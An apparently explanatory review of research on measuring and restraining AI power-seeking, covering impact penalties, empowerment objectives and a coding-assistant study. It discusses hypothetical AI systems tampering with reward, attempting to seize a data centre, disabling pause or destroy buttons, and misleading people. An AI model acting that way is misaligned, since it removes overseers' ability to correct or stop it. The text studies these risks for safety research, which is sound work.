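The objection about designers is harder to answer. People choose what to reward, and Thorstad expects their choices to matter. Defenders can point out that those choices often go wrong. In one example he discusses, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that such errors scale up to systems that understand human morality. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer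 whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. The model could therefore recognise the right answer in a conversation, but that is weak evidence about what a system with the same knowledge would do when it can act. Thorstad himself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

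Another kind of reply adds an assumption about one type of system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers an agent trained to maximise its total future reward. Such an agent may be like a bear that does tricks for fish until it realises it can take the fish. If the agent could tamper with its own reward mechanism, it would gain the most by doing so and then ensuring that nobody could switch it off or undo the change. This gives it a specific reason to take control from people, which the theorems don't provide. However, this argument relies on the assumption that the trained system cares about reward itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that Turner has argued against this assumption.

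Usefulness might not be the only reason agents seek power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that an agent driven to reduce its uncertainty about the world will prefer places where it has more control, because it can discover more there. The argument assumes unlimited memory and computing power.

Tarsney's results help a forecaster mainly when a system has a realistic chance of near-total control. He counts money, energy and computing power as sources of power because they make an agent more effective at whatever it pursues. In ordinary circumstances, a forecaster needs either POWER or a count, for each action, of the final states it is the best way to reach. Either measure must be computed for the goals that training is likely to produce. Nobody yet knows the distribution of those goals for an advanced system, so the theorems give a reason to check for power-seeking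 but can't yet be used to estimate how likely it is.

### Penalising an AI for changing its own power

Designers can restrain an AI system without predicting its goals. Such restraints are needed because designers often reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a simulated grid world from 2017 in which an agent had to minimise the number of dry tomatoes in view. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

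In 2020, Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, or AUP. An AUP agent keeps its possibly flawed reward function but pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out the formula. The designer supplies N side goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could attain for side goal i by taking action a in state s and then following the best policy for that goal. Let a₀ be a default action, such as doing nothing. Then

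penalty(s, a) = the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent no longer maximises its original reward R(s, a) but

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / (the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, a₀)).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could attain by default, so the units of reward don't affect it. The designers hope that an action with large effects on many side goals probably also affects whatever they forgot to mention. The penalty counts losses as much as gains, which makes the agent less inclined to preserve or manipulate particular abilities.

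In the terms used earlier, the penalty is a 1-norm on lists of attainable values. The choice of side goals therefore determines how much each kind of power counts, as units and weights do for other norms. If a designer leaves out an important kind of goal, the penalty does not include the power to achieve it.

### Pricing a five per cent chance of control

How well the penalty works depends on how well the model handles chance. Suppose an AI system could attain a value of 0.2 on each of its side goals by doing nothing. It has one opportunity to seize control of a data centre. With probability 0.05, the attempt succeeds and raises every value to 1. Otherwise, nobody notices the attempt and the values stay at 0.2.

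| Treatment of chance | Attainable value after the attempt | Penalty as a share of the default |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 | 0.2 |
| Determinised, with success as the result | 1 | 4 |
| Determinised, with the most likely result | 0.2 | 0 |

If λ = 1 and the attempt would also add 0.1 to the system's expected task reward, its net value under the full probabilities is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A model that assumes the most likely result predicts no gain of power, so the system would try. If fourteen such opportunities come up, the model predicts no gain from any of them, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is more than half.

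If a model treats success as certain, a one-in-a-million chance of control receives the same penalty as a certain coup. The system would then have to avoid many ordinary actions. If it did take a risk, it would have no incentive to keep the risk small.

Determinised models, which treat one possible outcome of an action as certain, make forecasts inaccurate in the same way. Suppose an agent values control at 1, getting caught and shut down at 0, and its present position at u. If an attempt to take control has a 5% chance of success, the agent will try when u is below 0.05. A model that treats success as certain predicts that every agent with u below 1 will try. A model that assumes the most likely result, failure, predicts that no agent with u above 0 will try.

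Even with the full probabilities, the formula can miss changes in power because Qᵢ is already an average. If a failed attempt slightly weakens the system, it might attain only 0.158 of each side goal. The expected value after the attempt is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.158, or about 0.2. The possible gain cancels the likely loss, so the penalty almost vanishes. Measuring the change for each result before averaging avoids this. The average change is then 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.042, or about 0.08, which is a penalty of 0.4.

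The formula also barely penalizes a system for using power it already has. If the system could make the same attempt tomorrow, it can attain almost as much after doing nothing today as after trying now, so the penalty for trying now is close to zero. Miles raised this problem with his question about the AI in the box. To restrain the use of existing power, an overseer has to compare the attempt with a default in which the system never makes it.

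### Restraints since attainable utility preservation

Overman and Bayati list three limitations of the original method. It requires the best attainable value for every side goal, it gives no principled way to choose λ, and it guarantees nothing about how often things will go wrong. In their method, several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default. The program raises λ after a harmful result and lowers it after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays below a chosen target.

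In a test on software repairs, weaker overseers used the method to constrain a stronger agent that was deliberately misaligned. A second test used text-based games with ethical violations. In both tests, the rate of violations closely matched the target. The method suits repeated harms that people can see and count. It is less suited to a seizure of power, which might count as only one violation but leave nobody able to raise λ afterwards.

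A system can also reduce other people's abilities while leaving its own unchanged. If it locks a resident out of a room it doesn't need, it may still be able to achieve its side goals as easily as before. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly objects that AUP protects the agent's own options. It also objects to adding this protection as a term in the reward, because a task with a high enough reward can outweigh that term. It proposes applying a constraint first, so that the system pursues its objective only through actions acceptable to the people affected.

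An AI that only gives advice needs a restraint that works over time. In Oberman's model, each message can increase the share ε of a person's behaviour that follows the advice:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where δ is how fast reliance fades and η is how strongly the message encourages it. If δ = 0 and η = 0.1, a person who starts at zero follows the advice more than half the time after seven messages. Every one of those messages could recommend exactly what the person would have done anyway, so a check on how far each message changes behaviour would find nothing.

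An adviser rewarded for approval can gain by making a person rely on it, depending on how long the relationship lasts. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal adviser builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Clearing the adviser's memory often enough removes this incentive, and a fixed cap on ε limits how much guaranteed value the person can lose, but neither restores what the person has already lost.

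The measures best suited to restraining an AI are distances between the lotteries it can cause and those that would occur without it, with the probabilities of outcomes kept intact. Total variation covers every kind of change, and a Wasserstein distance based on harm helps when some changes matter much more than others. A designer who wants to protect people also has to check which outcomes those people can still guarantee.

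### Making human power the objective

Heitzig and Potham go further and have an AI system maximise human power. In their 2025 experiment, they placed a simulated robot and a simulated person in a small grid world. The person wanted to reach a particular square behind a locked door but couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know which square the person wanted and treated every open square as a possible goal. Its only reward came from the measure described earlier, which squares the person's chance of attaining each goal, so that reliable chances count for more, and adds up the results.

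In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The last step is the most interesting because a robot rewarded only for opening doors would have no reason to do it. But the experiment involved only one person and few states, and it used an accurate model of how that person behaves.

When there are several people, the robot also has to decide whose power matters most. Let X be a person's score before taking the logarithm, so a person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has X = k. In the experiment's version of the objective, the robot tries to keep the sum of 1/X over all people low. If two people have two options each, the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the robot takes one option from the first person, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum stays above 1 however many options the second person gains.

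This protection weakens as the group grows. With three people who have two options each, the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes away one person's last real choice and gives the other two more than four options each, the sum falls below 1.5 and the robot's score improves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* shows that replacing 1/X with 1/X^ξ strengthens the protection. If everyone starts with two options, a person's last choice is then protected against any gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others. With ξ = 3, that is seven others, which is still too few for a town.

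### Incentives this objective creates

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out what a machine with this kind of objective would do in simple situations. Some of the results are attractive. The machine would offer people a manageable number of options, make promises they can rely on, and usually divide resources equally. It would also tend to follow social norms, because people can plan better when others follow them.

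The machine would sometimes ask for confirmation too. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B and presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The machine can require the same order k times in a row, starting again if the orders conflict. Each press takes time, so the model discounts the result by a factor of 0.99 per press. The person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if one order is enough, 0.964 if the machine asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The machine therefore asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

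The results for off switches are less reassuring. In the model, a machine can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help. It generally leaves the pause button enabled, unless it expects people to use the button often or to lose a lot while the machine is paused.

A pause button gives a person an extra choice, worth 1 bit of power. If pausing the machine reduces the person's power from 100 bits to 90, and the person pauses it a fraction p of the time, the average loss is roughly 10p bits. When p is above about 0.1, this loss outweighs the 1 bit gained, so the machine disables the button. In the paper's simulation with these figures, the threshold was about 1 in 11.

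So the more helpful the machine believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused. That is dangerous because people most need a pause button when the machine is wrong about how helpful it is. The calculation treats the 10-bit benefit as known. If the machine instead assigned a probability of 0.2 to a fault that would make it leave people 30 bits worse off than if it were paused, its expected benefit would fall to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 bits. It would then keep the button enabled unless people paused it more than about half the time. The paper's appendix suggests a related change, in which the machine assumes a small chance of becoming corrupted and counts human power negatively if that happens.

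Other incentives are also doubtful. The machine might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate. It might also gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research whose results only it can understand. And it might move power between people or from one time to another. Heitzig and Potham reply that it isn't clear these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the formula measures it. But someone who doubts that the formula captures what matters about power has no reason to accept this argument about deception. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for misleading people about how others behave, and ask for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

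They also stop short of fully maximising the score, because maximising a measure that misses some subtle part of power may drive that part to a very bad level. As a further safeguard, designers could forbid the machine to reduce guaranteed value, whatever it does to the total.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An objective that covers only one person's power can lead an assistant to reduce someone else's, even if the formula is sound. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports simulations with a user, a bystander and an assistant in grid worlds with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, and a new goal appears when they arrive. The assistant can move boxes, and its reward is the user's effective empowerment, which measures how much information the user's actions carry into later states. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what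 it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

The bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The assistant had nothing to gain from harming the bystander, but it also had no reason to avoid blocking the bystander's way while clearing a path for the user. More capable assistants didn't always do more damage, and changing the objective greatly changed the results even in the same layout. The simulated people never adapted to the assistant, though, whereas a real bystander might object or take another route.

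### Training coding assistants to empower programmers

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often write a long block that starts well but then relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. The goal was an assistant that writes the obvious part and stops when there is a real decision to make.

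The method, called Empower, trains the assistant on existing programs and needs no ratings from people. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then finds the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold of 2^(−η), where the researchers choose η, and trains the assistant to suggest that continuation. With η = 0.32, the threshold is about 0.8, so the assistant learns to add only highly predictable text. With η = 4, it is 1/16, which allows longer suggestions.

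Entropy limits empowerment because the information that a person's next piece of text carries about the future can't exceed the entropy of that text. Predictable text therefore gives the person little control, and an assistant can write it without taking much control away. Unpredictable text doesn't necessarily give the person much control, since it can be hard to predict either because the programmer faces an important choice or because variable names are arbitrary. The estimate also uses a language model's uncertainty in place of the programmer's, and the model has no access to the problem that the programmer is trying to solve.

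Ellis and colleagues trained three small models as assistants, using attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. They tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a larger language model playing the programmer. On average, training with Empower led to correct programs nearly three times as often as ordinary fine-tuning did.

They also ran a study with 18 people that compared the trained assistant with the same model without extra training, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

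| Result | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference is statistically significant (p = 0.015). Sixty-one per cent of participants found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but with so few people this could easily be chance. Although Empower had a higher acceptance rate, participants accepted fewer of its suggestions in total. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted per person for Empower and about 21 for the untrained model. Participants also rejected far fewer of Empower's suggestions.

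The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from measuring empowerment. A different rule for making suggestions shorter might also have pleased people, although the simulated tests did include assistants trained to write suggestions of short, fixed lengths. No one measured whether programmers could attain more of their goals or whether they became dependent on the assistant. All the programming problems came from competitions.

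### Evidence from real systems

| Use | Suitable measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a system will seek | POWER, or a count of best final states, for goals that training is likely to produce | Nobody knows the distribution of those goals |
| Restraining a system | Distance between the lotteries it can cause and the default | Small effects add up, and averages can hide rare seizures of control |
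| Protecting or raising human power | People's chances of attaining goals, with guaranteed value as a minimum | The system acts on its own model of people |
| Monitoring a system's abilities | Estimated empowerment | Irrelevant variety counts as control |

Prediction has the least evidence from working AI systems. *The Veto Variable* observes that researchers have so far proved or measured power-seeking only in idealised models and small grid worlds, and leaves open whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Overman and Bayati tested restraint using language models on realistic software tasks, but their overseers scored actions directly and didn't compute anyone's power. The main test of human power as an objective with real people is the study of 18 programmers, which used a rough stand-in for empowerment.

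The evidence for using these measures in monitoring is somewhat better. In experiments by Song and colleagues, an agent's estimated empowerment rose when it logged in with a password it had found. They explain that higher empowerment means higher expected reward if rewards are uniformly distributed. The simplest version of POWER makes the same assumption. Empowerment estimates can flag new access, but they don't show whether the system sought that access to gain power or because its task required it.
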